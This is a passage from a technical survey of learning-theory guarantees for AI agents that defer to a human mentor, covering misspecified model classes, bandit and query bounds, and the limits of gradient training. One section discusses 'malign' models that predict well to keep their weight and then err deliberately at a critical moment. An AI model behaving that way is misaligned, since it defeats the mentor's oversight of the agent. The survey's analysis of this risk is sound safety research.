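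The failure in Ryabko's example can't happen with a countable class, because the prior then adds only a constant, ln(1/w), to the loss bound. A network with finitely many weight settings therefore avoids this failure in the long run. But if the network takes a billion bits to describe, the constant could be hundreds of millions of nats, and its effect could last longer than any mentor is available.

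Ryabko concludes that it is better to take a class large enough to contain the truth, even if no predictor can then bring the average loss to zero. For such a class, he proves that after n steps some Bayesian mixture comes within about 8 log₂ n bits of any other predictor, apart from smaller terms, which is about 160 bits after a million steps.

This supports larger classes, but Ryabko suggests treating whatever the designers can't model as an arbitrary sequence, which is somewhat different from adding weights to a network. The class then contains the truth by construction, but the agent never learns to predict that part of the world. If that part matters to its decisions, the agent may have to keep asking its mentor about it.

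### Whether a benign model stays near the top

The imitator's top set also has to contain a benign model if some of the others are *malign*, meaning that they predict well to keep their weight and then err deliberately at a critical moment. One benign model is enough to create disagreement at that moment, so the imitator asks the mentor. Abram Demski and Michael Cohen argued in the comments on Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) about whether a benign model would stay in the top set without realizability.

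Demski's objection about a person's quirks becomes more serious when some models are malign. In his example, an imitator learns to act like a woman called Sally. A benign model, Ted, is right about her taste in flowers, and a malign one, Jerry, is right about butter. If butter suddenly matters, Ted may drop out of the hundred most likely models, leaving only malign ones, which can together mislead the imitator. Demski's best point is that without realizability the models' ranks can change without limit, so no number of top models is large enough to rule this out.

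Cohen replied that an agent has a finite lifetime. The model that is best at the end can't have had a vanishingly small weight earlier, because that weight would have been unlikely to recover, so a small enough α keeps the model in the top set throughout. The log-odds between the 50.7/49.3 and 49.3/50.7 valve models typically swing by about 28 nats over a million observations, which requires an α of around 10⁻¹². For the 60/40 and 40/60 models, the swing is about 405 nats, and α has to be around 10⁻¹⁷⁶. Cohen's reply therefore works reasonably well for close models and moderate lifetimes, but α has to shrink as the lifetime grows.

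Cohen's best point is that if no realistic model can capture everything about Sally, that limits malign models as much as benign ones. For each malign model that is right about butter, a broad class should also contain a benign model that is right about it. The outcome then depends on the relative weight of benign and malign models, much as it does when the class contains the truth. Cohen added that an intelligent system could generate a new model combining what Ted knows about flowers with what Jerry knows about butter.

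Demski called this a new way of thinking about the problem and asked Cohen to spell it out. The argument depends on a thorough search. Cohen granted that a more efficient method of generating models might miss the benign version, and he did not claim to have a method that reliably finds it. The symmetry argument is persuasive for an agent that lists every program up to some length, but a small set of trained networks may not include both versions.

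Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning theory for AI alignment, commented on Cohen's earlier post about the imitator, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Kosoy thought the post's main weakness was the realizability assumption, more than the difference between Bayesian inference and deep learning. Kosoy preferred to fix this with hypotheses that cover only the parts of reality the agent has enough computing power to model. Another commenter was "fairly uncertain" whether that would work.

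### Models that leave things out

An ordinary Bayesian model has to give a probability to every observation, so Ted loses weight for poor predictions about butter even though Ted is useful for knowing about flowers. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, relaxes this requirement. Kosoy described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a framework for handling non-realizability in reinforcement learning.

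In Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a model assigns each action a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes. A model is true if the actual distribution always lies within its set. The actual distribution may be a different member of the set each time, and may depend on the agent's past actions. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict objects fairly precisely but people only within a range of possibilities.

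Suppose a true model implies that opening a valve earns a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 1, while keeping it shut always earns 0.5. The best reward the agent can guarantee is 0.5, by keeping the valve shut. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against this guaranteed value. If opening the valve would actually earn the reward 90 percent of the time, an agent with no regret in this sense may still earn only 0.5. It would do better if the class also contained a more precise true model, such as one with a range of 0.8 to 1, because the regret bound applies to every true model in the class.

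The realizability assumption becomes much easier to satisfy, but it is still needed. A model that allows anything to happen is always true but guarantees nothing, so designers need a class containing a model that is both true and informative about the dangers.

Kosoy's 2024 work on robust linear bandits gave a regret bound that grows as √T over T rounds and quadratically with the dimension of the model class. Appel and Kosoy made the dependence on dimension linear. For tasks divided into episodes, with finitely many states and actions, they also improved regret growth from T^(2/3) to √T, so halving the bound on average regret takes four times as many episodes instead of eight. They do not give an efficient algorithm, and whether any efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret in this setting is an open problem.

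They also criticize bounds that add a term proportional to the misfit and the number of steps. Such bounds typically require a model that is close to the truth in every state, while realistic approximations tend to fail outside particular regions. The ln(1/w) + nε bound requires the model to be close only on average over the data the agent sees, so it doesn't cover a rare state where the model fails.

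These results do not yet give a guarantee for mentor-deferring agents. The learner has no mentor and finds out what actions do by trying them. A regret bound that grows as √T also permits a limited number of terrible episodes, which is acceptable only if the agent can start again after each one.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops the need for a complete model in another way. It sets probabilities like prices in a market where simple programs place bets. It guarantees that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A program that can predict only butter can bet on butter and stay out of the market for flowers, so it keeps its money when flowers become important. If the market kept mispricing butter in a way this program could exploit, its profits would grow without limit, so the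 prices eventually have to correct the error.

Demski regards logical induction as a real theoretical answer to realizability but concedes that it requires an unrealistic amount of computation. The known algorithm is far too slow to run on practical problems. Its main guarantees also hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on the number of errors before then. An agent facing an irreversible action needs accurate probabilities before it acts, but a logical inductor may correct its probabilities only afterwards.

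## Query and bandit guarantees without an exact model

Learning theorists have also proved guarantees that don't use a prior. Some limit the number of questions a learner asks, and others limit the reward it loses. Several hold even when the model class contains only an approximation to the truth. But they require different kinds of closeness to the truth, and networks achieve some kinds more easily than others.

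### "I don't know" with an imperfect class

The KWIK definition requires a learner's error to be at most ε whenever it gives an output. No learner can meet this requirement if the best function in its class is off by much more than ε, so Szita and Szepesvári relaxed the definition in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* to allow for approximation error. In a simple version, the learner knows an upper limit D on the best function's error, and its outputs can be off by at most a small multiple of D.

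The enumeration algorithm needs only small changes to meet this requirement, at least for a finite class and noise-free answers. It deletes a function only if the mentor's answer differs from that function's output by more than D, so the best function always survives. It asks the mentor only if the surviving functions' outputs for a new input span more than 2D. The answer then can't be within D of both the highest and the lowest output, so each question removes at least one function, and |H| − 1 questions are still enough. When the algorithm doesn't ask, it returns the midpoint of the outputs, which is within D of the best function's output and therefore within 2D of the truth.

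The designers have to supply D. The algorithm may delete the best function if D is too low, and the guarantee permits large errors if it is too high. For the straight lines and the step-shaped valve policy, D has to be at least 0.5, so the guarantee allows an error of 1, which is the valve's whole range.

Szita and Szepesvári prove that an efficient learner of this relaxed kind still leads to an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. But they find that learning can become much slower, even on simple problems.

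This can happen with linear functions. If the truth is exactly linear in 10,000 inputs and the answers have no noise, 10,000 questions are enough. Now suppose the truth is only nearly linear. 10,000 dimensions have room for about 70 billion directions that are almost at right angles to one another, with cosines no larger than 0.1. Suppose the true output is 0 in all of these directions except possibly one, where it is 1. A linear function that outputs 1 in that direction outputs at most 0.1 in the others, so D is 0.1.

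A learner that must be within 2D = 0.2 of the truth has no single output that works for both 0 and 1, so it has to ask about each direction until it finds the exception, which could take 70 billion questions. An approximation error of 0.1 therefore makes the linear class as hard to learn as the panel of switches.

### Exceptions and mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues reduce the number of questions by allowing some mistakes, but they still assume that the class contains the truth. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, consider yes-or-no answers and assume only that the truth disagrees with some function in the class on at most l inputs.

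Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that, for some finite classes, any learner that asks a finite number of questions must make at least l mistakes. A class with just one function, "keep the valve shut", shows why. If there are infinitely many possible situations, the learner must eventually stop asking and keep the valve shut, and an adversary can then present the l exceptions. For some infinite classes with Littlestone dimension d, the minimum rises to l + d mistakes. They also give an algorithm that limits the number of questions, but a learner that uses it must accept these mistakes.

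Allowing for errors in a model class can greatly increase the number of queries a learner needs, even when the class is exactly right. *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that looks for the lowest-scoring item in a pool of n. For one class constructed in the paper, a learner that assumes the class is right needs a fixed number of queries, however large n is. Let δ be the learner's permitted failure probability. A learner that must also succeed when the class is wrong about a single item needs at least on the order of n/log(n/δ) queries on some problems where the class is exactly right. With a million items and δ near one in a million, that is about 36,000 queries, ignoring constants.

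How much performance suffers without realizability depends on the function class. For threshold functions, which include the valve mentor's policy, Katz-Samuels and colleagues note that existing algorithms that don't assume realizability match the best performance possible with it. This holds when the learner can choose which readings to ask about.

Another approach is to assign penalties to both questions and mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK learning as the case where a mistake has an infinite penalty and an abstention has a finite one, provided the learner sees the right answer in every round. If both penalties are finite, the learner can have a regret guarantee without realizability. Finite penalties are reasonable if a mistake is as bad as, say, a hundred questions, but less so if a mistake is irreversible.

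### When the expert is outside the class

With an expert's help, an agent can sometimes learn from a huge class with little data. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) study a learner that tries to do about as well as the best policy in a given class. They measure the difficulty by the class's *spanning capacity*. In an environment where every action has a fixed result, one can count the state-action pairs that at least one policy in the class can reach at a given step. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all steps and all such environments.

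With two actions and H steps, the spanning capacity can be as large as 2^H. But if each policy takes action 1 in only one state and action 0 everywhere else, the capacity is at most H + 1, however many policies the class contains. Jia and colleagues prove that a learner with a simulator needs a number of samples that grows with the spanning capacity, and that this number is enough, up to factors that depend on H and the logarithm of the class size.

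They then add an expert. The learner can name a state and an action, and the expert reports how much total reward would follow if it took over after that action. This is more than a mentor usually provides, since a mentor only picks an action. If the expert's own policy is in the class, an existing algorithm called AggreVaTe removes the dependence on spanning capacity. Ignoring constants, it needs

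(A²H²/ε²) · ln(|Π|/δ)

runs in the environment and the same number of expert queries. Here A is the number of actions, |Π| is the number of policies, and ε is the permitted loss when the total reward is at most 1.

This is good news for large networks, because doubling the number of weights only roughly doubles the number of queries. With two actions, 50 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the 420-weight network from earlier would need about five billion queries. That is a lot, but the spanning capacity could be as high as 10¹⁵.

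Without realizability, this advantage can disappear. Jia and colleagues sketch a proof using an environment shaped like a branching tree, where the learner chooses between two actions at each step:

- One hidden branch leads to a state where one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing.
- Every other branch leads to a random final state. In each final state one of the two actions earns 1, but the correct action follows no pattern.
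- The expert knows the correct action in every final state, so it can earn 1 from almost anywhere. If the learner asks about an early choice, the expert reports that both actions are worth 1.

The learner's class contains C policies, each following a fixed sequence of actions. One of them reaches the hidden branch and earns a reward of 1, which matches the expert, but the expert's early answers don't help the learner find it. To get within 1/4 of the best reward, any learner needs a number of queries proportional to C, to either the expert or a simulator. C is also the spanning capacity of the class and can be as large as 2^H.

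Enlarging the class doesn't solve this problem. Adding every possible pattern of final actions would put the expert's policy in the class, but ln|Π| would then be at least about 0.7 × 2^H, so AggreVaTe's bound would be exponential in H too.

Jia and colleagues call it "unreasonable" to assume that a class of neural networks trained with feedback from human annotators contains the expert's policy. Human judgments are surely more patterned than the final states in their proof, so a network of practical size might approximate them. But closeness in reward is not enough. In the proof, the best policy in the class earns exactly as much as the expert, and the learner still can't find it efficiently.

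### Small errors with large consequences

An agent's own choices can make a harmless approximation harmful. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example in which a learner sees a number x between 0 and 1 and picks one of two actions. Action 1 earns 0 when x is at most 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Action 2 always earns 0.5. The learner wrongly assumes that both rewards are linear in x.

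If the learner picks actions at random, its best line for action 1 is the same y = 1.5x − 0.25 as in the valve example. That line predicts the reward badly near the step, but it crosses 0.5 exactly where the best action changes. The learner therefore makes the best choice for every x, even though its model is wrong.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated this problem with LinUCB, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible reward under a linear model. After a few hundred observations, the estimated lines were close to the best ones and the regret was small. But LinUCB then mostly chose action 1 for high values of x, where that action always earns 1. The new data pulled the line away from its best position, and the regret per round rose again. In the extreme case, a line fitted only to data from the best policy would predict a reward of 1 for action 1 everywhere. An agent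 that relied on this line would always choose action 1 and lose 0.25 per round on average.

Even a tiny approximation error can have this effect. In the example in the paper's appendix, action 1 earns 0.1 except when x is in the top fraction θ of its range, where it earns 1. The reward for action 2 is exactly linear and starts at 1, and action 2 is the better choice outside that top fraction. A constant prediction of 0.1 for action 1 is wrong only in the top fraction, so the best linear model has a mean squared error of at most θ/2, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ when θ is one in a million.

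The best policy chooses action 1 only in the top fraction, so action 1 always earns 1 in the data from this policy. As the data accumulate, LinUCB's confidence intervals tighten around a flat line at 1. The resulting policy chooses action 1 everywhere and loses at least 0.4275 per round, however small θ is. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a Bayesian linear learner's posterior would settle on the same line.

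This is worrying for a mentor-deferring agent that learns about rewards, because a warm-up with an excellent mentor would produce this kind of data. If the agent asked only when its confidence intervals were wide, it wouldn't ask here. An agent that copied the mentor's choices would avoid this problem, but it would still have to learn where the mentor switches actions.

The model in this example has a small average error but a large worst-case error, since it is off by almost 0.9 near the step. A small worst-case error would rule the example out, but it can still cause a much larger loss. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, describe a lower bound by Lattimore and colleagues for linear bandits with d dimensions. If the best linear model is within ε of the truth everywhere, regret over T rounds must still grow in proportion to

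d√T + ε√d·T

in the worst case. The error per round can therefore be √d times as large as the approximation error.

The nearly perpendicular directions from the KWIK example explain most of this. In 10,000 dimensions, a million actions can have pairwise cosines no larger than about 0.074. If one action earns 0.13 and the others earn nothing, some linear function is within 0.01 of the truth for every action, but the learner still has to try about half a million actions on average to find the good one. The difference in reward is about 13 times the approximation error. This ratio is smaller than √d, which is 100, because it also depends on the logarithm of the number of actions.

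The problem is worse for sequences of actions, because the number of possible sequences doubles with each extra yes-or-no choice. Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that the number of samples needed to learn even linear policies can grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the task.

### Guarantees that charge for the misfit

Algorithms can achieve this lower bound. Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm has to know ε in advance. Foster and colleagues removed this requirement and replaced the worst-case error with a less demanding measure. Their ε is the root-mean-square, over all rounds, of the largest error among the actions available in each round.

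With d = 100 and ε = 0.001, the misfit term is smaller than the d√T term for the first 100 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A small misfit is therefore acceptable if the aim is a high average reward. But over a million rounds, the misfit term alone allows a total loss of 10,000, which is enough for 10,000 of the worst outcomes if each is a loss of 1.

The factor √d need not grow with the size of a network. Foster and colleagues require predictions to be linear only in the action, and let them depend on the situation in any way that the class allows. If a network predicts a separate loss for each of four actions, d is 4 and the factor is 2, however many weights the network has. The size of the class matters because the bound also depends on how well some algorithm can predict losses in sequence using that class. For a finite class, this prediction regret can be as low as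 about ln|H|. For the 420-weight network, the resulting term is about 6 percent of the maximum loss per round after 100 million rounds, again ignoring constants.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose a different remedy for the drifting line. Their algorithm, Epsilon-FALCON, chooses actions at random for a fixed share of the time. When it fits a new model to the rest of its data, it considers only models that fit the random data nearly as well as possible. This stops the agent's own choices from pulling the model far from the best line. The regret bound is the one under realizability plus a term proportional to T that depends on the mean squared error under random actions.

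Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, extend a related algorithm to large action sets and general reward models. Their algorithm, OE2D, fits a model to batches of past data, much as networks are ordinarily trained, and needs only about log T fits in T rounds. Their main analysis assumes realizability, but they also extend it to misspecified models.

A term proportional to T seems unavoidable if the model can be off by ε for every action, because the learner may never find out which of two nearly equal actions is better. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this term by allowing larger errors for worse actions. It assumes the error for each action is at most a fraction ρ of the amount by which that action falls short of the best one. With ρ = 0.1, the model may be off by up to 0.05 for an action that earns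 0.5 less than the best action, but it must be exactly right about the best action.

Under this condition, a bad action can never look as good as the best one. An action that earns 1 less than the best will still appear to earn at least 0.9 less. Liu and colleagues prove that if ρ is at most about 1/√d, one algorithm's regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. LinUCB achieves the same rate but requires a smaller ρ, at most about 1/(d√log T).

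*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee for tasks with many steps. Its method repeatedly fits a model of the environment and uses it to plan. Even if no model in the class is exact, the method finds a near-optimal policy as long as one achieves low training error and the learner has data from the situations that matter for good performance (a good exploration distribution). A capable mentor could plausibly provide much of this data.

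### Which kinds of closeness networks provide

The table compares what these guarantees need with what the approximation theorems for networks provide.

| Guarantee | Closeness required | Do the network theorems provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration with a known error | Worst-case error of at most D | Yes for continuous targets if the network is large enough, but they don't reveal D for a given network and an unknown mentor |
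| Zhang and Chaudhuri | Disagreement on at most l inputs | No, since even a very narrow region of wrong decisions can contain infinitely many inputs |
| Jia and colleagues, with an expert | The expert's exact policy | Only on a finite set of states, and the class may have to be enormous |
| Foster and colleagues | Small root-mean-square error over the run, using the worst available action in each round | Yes for continuous targets, through a small worst-case error |
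| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Small mean squared error under random actions | Yes for targets that don't oscillate much |
| Liu and colleagues | Error proportional to each action's shortfall | No, since a network within ε everywhere can still be wrong about the best action |
| *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Low training error for some model | Often, since an overparameterized network can fit its training data exactly |

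Krishnamurthy and colleagues' guarantee is the most promising match for Barron's theorem, which limits a network's mean squared error for a fixed distribution of inputs. Epsilon-FALCON measures error in the same way. If the situations are independent samples from one source, its random actions keep that distribution fixed whatever the agent has learned.

The analysis also requires a convex class, so the average of any two models in the class must also be in it. Networks of a fixed width don't satisfy this, because averaging two of them generally takes twice as many hidden units. But the analysis extends to the set of all weighted averages of members of a simpler class with finite VC dimension. If the simpler class consists of single hidden units, this set contains one-hidden-layer networks of unlimited width, with a limit on the total size of their output weights. Greater width therefore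 helps meet the convexity requirement without making the bound infinite. The part of the regret bound that doesn't depend on the misfit then grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving its average per round takes about 16 times as many rounds.

Epsilon-FALCON must choose some actions at random to test its model on actions it would otherwise avoid. This is the difficulty for an agent that faces irreversible actions. If one of those actions would flood a building, the agent can't safely try it, and a careful mentor won't demonstrate it either.

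## What gradient training can reach

The guarantees in the last section assume that an algorithm can find a good model in its class. With a network, that job falls to gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. People often run together three claims about this:

- Some setting of the weights computes the right function.
- Training finds weights that fit the data.
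- The weights that training finds also give the right answers away from the data.

Universal approximation theorems show only that good weights exist. Training may never find them, or it may produce a network that matches every answer the mentor gave but is still wrong about the situations in between.

### Why wide networks fit their data

In 2016, researchers replaced the labels in a dataset with random ones and found that gradient training could still fit them perfectly. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, explained why for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They followed the network's predictions instead of its weights, using the neural tangent kernel from the NeuralUCB proof:

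1. The kernel matrix H measures how much correcting the prediction on one example shifts the others, so the predictions u move towards the labels y at a rate of H(y − u).
2. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some λ > 0, every part of the error shrinks exponentially.
3. At the random starting weights of a wide network, H has such an eigenvalue as long as no two inputs point in the same direction.
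4. In a very wide network, each hidden unit needs to move only slightly to fit the data. Few units switch on or off for any example, so H barely changes and the error keeps shrinking to zero.

The eigenvalues also determine how long training takes. The matrix for the two nearly identical contexts in the NeuralUCB example has eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, so the network learns the difference between their labels about 200 times more slowly than the labels' average.

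The theorem requires a width that grows with the sixth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that factor alone is 10¹⁸, although Du and colleagues expected better analysis to reduce it. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended the result to deep networks and listed realistic widths as an open problem.

More importantly, the proof does not cover accuracy on new inputs. It requires the labels to be bounded but not to follow any pattern, so it applies equally to a careful mentor and to one who answers at random.

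The argument also relies on the network behaving like a linear model with fixed features. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) reports that networks in this regime perform worse than ordinary ones, and no better than some classical linear methods. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve during training even in this regime. But the proof of zero training error doesn't depend on whether those features are useful.

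### A rule that barely affects the gradient

Suppose a panel has 30 switches, and the mentor opens the valve when an odd number of switches in a secret subset are on. This kind of rule is called a *parity*, and 30 switches allow about a billion of them. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on random parities. The networks had ten hidden units per input bit, more than enough to represent any parity exactly. Learning became harder as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

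Each answer from the mentor is one equation about the subset, so 30 independent answers determine it. An agent that used the enumeration algorithm would never need more than 30 questions, so the difficulty isn't a shortage of data.

Gradient descent fails because the gradient is almost the same whichever subset the mentor uses. With squared error, the average gradient for each weight depends on the mentor only through the correlation between the mentor's answers and the effect of a small change in that weight on the network's output.

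Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all switch settings, so they are uncorrelated with each other. A single function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated ones. Its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most its own mean square, which leaves about a billionth for each parity on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express this as

variance of the gradient across possible mentors ≤ G²/|H|,

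where |H| is now the number of possible parities and G² limits the mean squared effect of small weight changes on the output. With 30 switches, the typical difference between two mentors' gradients is about G/33,000. A gradient estimated from B random examples has sampling noise of roughly G/√B, so the difference stands out only when B is around a billion, which is about the number of settings on the panel. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network doesn't avoid the problem.

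Real mentors probably don't follow parities of 15 switches, and parities of fewer switches are easier to learn. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on inputs of up to 30 bits, where the rule was the parity of two, three or four of those bits. With the right learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in each setting learned the rule within 100,000 steps, though a few architectures needed larger batches. None of a million runs learned it early, so training wasn't a random search. At the start, the gradient is slightly different for the bits that matter, and training gradually amplifies this difference.

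Yet the measured error usually stayed near 50 percent for most of the run and then fell suddenly, so someone watching the error could not have predicted whether a network would succeed.

The number of training steps needed to learn a parity rises steeply with the number of relevant bits. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that ordinary networks need at least about d^(k−1) steps when k of d bits are relevant. With 30 bits, that is 27,000 steps for four relevant bits and about 2 × 10¹³ for ten.

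### When the mentor shows the steps

Training becomes much easier if the network also gets feedback on intermediate results. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several images, each of a line sloping up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. Training only on the final answer worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also trained the network on the slope in each image, it learned within 2,500 steps.

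Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024). They break a parity into steps that each combine two bits, so a parity of eight bits takes seven steps. If training supplies the correct result of every step, the transformer learns the parity in a single gradient update. With 30 switches there are only 435 possible pairs for the first step, so the gradient carries far more information about the right pair than about the whole subset. However, the model has a built-in component for combining two bits, so training only has to find which bits to combine.

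*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) proves that, for one task and under certain conditions, giving a transformer a scratchpad for intermediate work doesn't make learning efficient if the scratchpad is unsupervised. In the paper's experiments, scratchpads with well-chosen supervised steps did make learning efficient.

In most of the proofs about mentor-deferring agents, the mentor only picks an action. A Bayesian agent whose hypothesis class includes the mentor's rule could infer the rule from those actions, but a network trained by gradient descent may also need the mentor to explain the decisions.

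### Depth, batches and starting weights

A model *weakly approximates* a target if it does at least slightly better than a trivial guess. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove that if even very wide three-layer networks can't weakly approximate a target, gradient descent on a deep network makes almost no progress on it in any reasonable number of steps.

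One example is a valve setting that alternates between open and shut 2ⁿ times as the gauge reading goes from 0 to 1. A network with n layers can represent this function by repeatedly folding the interval, as in Yarotsky's construction, but a shallow network of practical size predicts the setting hardly better than chance. Gradient descent therefore can't find the deep solution.

A related theorem covers *statistical query* algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data. Such an algorithm can efficiently do better than guessing on a class of targets if and only if a linear model on some fixed, manageably sized set of features can too. No such linear model does better than guessing on parities, so statistical query algorithms can't do so efficiently either.

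The theorem about depth assumes exact gradients, a standard random start and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The targets it rules out change extremely fast. A shallow network can probably predict most human mentors better than chance, in which case the theorem doesn't rule out learning but doesn't guarantee it either.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if some efficient algorithm can learn a family of functions from examples, a neural network of manageable size can learn it with nearly the same accuracy through stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. The result covers parities. It fails when gradients are averaged over all the data or over large batches, because averaging removes the information in individual examples.

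The proof depends on starting weights that Abbe and Sandon construct so that training carries out the steps of another learning algorithm, such as solving the parity equations. They acknowledge that there may be no obvious practical reason to do this instead of running that algorithm directly. Because of their result, any proof of a general limit on gradient training must restrict the batch size, the noise or the starting weights. The result doesn't show that a network with random starting weights will learn what its mentor does.

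Pretrained models don't start from random weights, so the negative results don't apply to them directly. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) found that pretrained language models succeeded on some tasks that small transformers trained from scratch failed to learn, but failed on others that the small transformers learned.

### What trained transformers miss

Three of the tasks that proved hard to learn in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* are ones that transformers can represent:

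- parity;
- checking whether brackets balance when the nesting can be arbitrarily deep;
- *k-hop induction* for k of at least 2, which means finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol, reading what followed it, and repeating the search with that new symbol.

Theories based on representational capacity wrongly predicted that many such tasks would be easy to learn. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) found a similar gap between what a model can represent and what it learns in state-space models, an alternative to transformers that carries a running memory.

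*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves one such failure for the majority function, which outputs whichever of two values is more common. Transformers can compute this function with suitable weights, but gradient descent fails to find those weights in the setting the paper studies.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) studies inputs for which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. On long inputs, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely has many such inputs. Parity and a rule that depends only on the first bit have none, and the paper proves that both are unlearnable for long enough inputs. A mentor whose decision depends on one early event in a long history could therefore be hard to imitate, even though the rule is simple to state.

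In two studies of multiplication, the obstacle to learning was the training setup rather than the size of the model class. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) traced transformers' failure to learn multi-digit multiplication to the long-range links between digits, and fixed it by also training the model to predict a running sum. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers in one pass and found that separators in the input made the carries learnable.

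Written reasoning also helps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to solve tasks like the relabeled-valve task by writing down each step. But with standard training, the skill extends only to sequences up to a fixed number of times longer than those in training.

Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, prove a more general limit. If a transformer has a fixed set of symbols and standard ways of marking positions, it can learn a written procedure that works on inputs of every length only for tasks in TC⁰, the class that already limits transformers without written steps. It follows, as *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) points out, that this kind of learning fails at infinitely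 many lengths for any task outside TC⁰. Kraus and colleagues also show that the limit disappears if the set of symbols can grow with the input. The same problem arises for an agent whose history gets longer at every step, because it must handle ever longer inputs.

Trained networks can still discover rules that go beyond their examples. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), small transformers learned a rule that sets each cell's next state to the parity of three cells. Each of the eight possible three-cell patterns was withheld from training in turn and then used as the test. Methods that interpolate between known examples provably get the withheld pattern wrong every time, but the transformers often got it right. For two of the patterns, though, some runs succeeded by every measure available during training but learned a different rule that also fit the training data.

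### Accuracy everywhere

A network that predicts new examples well on average can still be badly wrong on some inputs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender illustrate this by training a network on 1,000 values of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as large.

Adcock and Dexter found empirically that training generally fell short of the accuracy that approximation theory shows is possible, and called this the *theory-to-practice gap*. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) later proved that the gap exists, in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*. They consider functions that networks with n weights can approximate with a worst-case error of at most about n^(−α), where α can be arbitrarily large. If a learner knows only this about a function and sees its values at m points, no algorithm can guarantee a worst-case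 error that shrinks faster than about m^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the guaranteed worst-case error takes at least about a thousand times as many samples, however well networks can approximate the function.

The gap is much smaller for root-mean-square error. If α is large, some algorithm can halve that error with little more than four times as many samples. Polynomials have no such gap, because algorithms can achieve the theoretical approximation rates of polynomials from samples. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) studies the same question for networks that map functions to functions.

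Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, give explicit numbers. In their setting, the truth can be any ReLU network with d inputs and L layers of up to 3d units each, so a learner that uses this architecture satisfies realizability exactly. To guarantee an error of at most ε at every input, any learning algorithm needs at least

m ≥ (Ω/32d)ᵈ · ε⁻ᵈ

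samples. If the only restriction is that no weight is larger than c, then Ω = cᴸ(3d)^(L−1)/48. With 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and an error of 1/1024, the formula gives about 10¹⁶⁰ samples.

The bound can also be uninformative. With ten inputs, three layers, weights of at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, it is less than one sample. But with seven layers and weights of at most 2, it exceeds 10⁷⁰ samples even if the permitted error is 0.5.

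The proof uses the same kind of bump as the lower bounds on the eluder dimension. No matter where a learner places its m samples, some small cube contains none of them. The class includes a network that outputs zero everywhere except for a bump inside that cube, and the learner can't distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero. Extra layers and larger weights allow steeper bumps, which fit into smaller cubes, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with both depth and the number of inputs.

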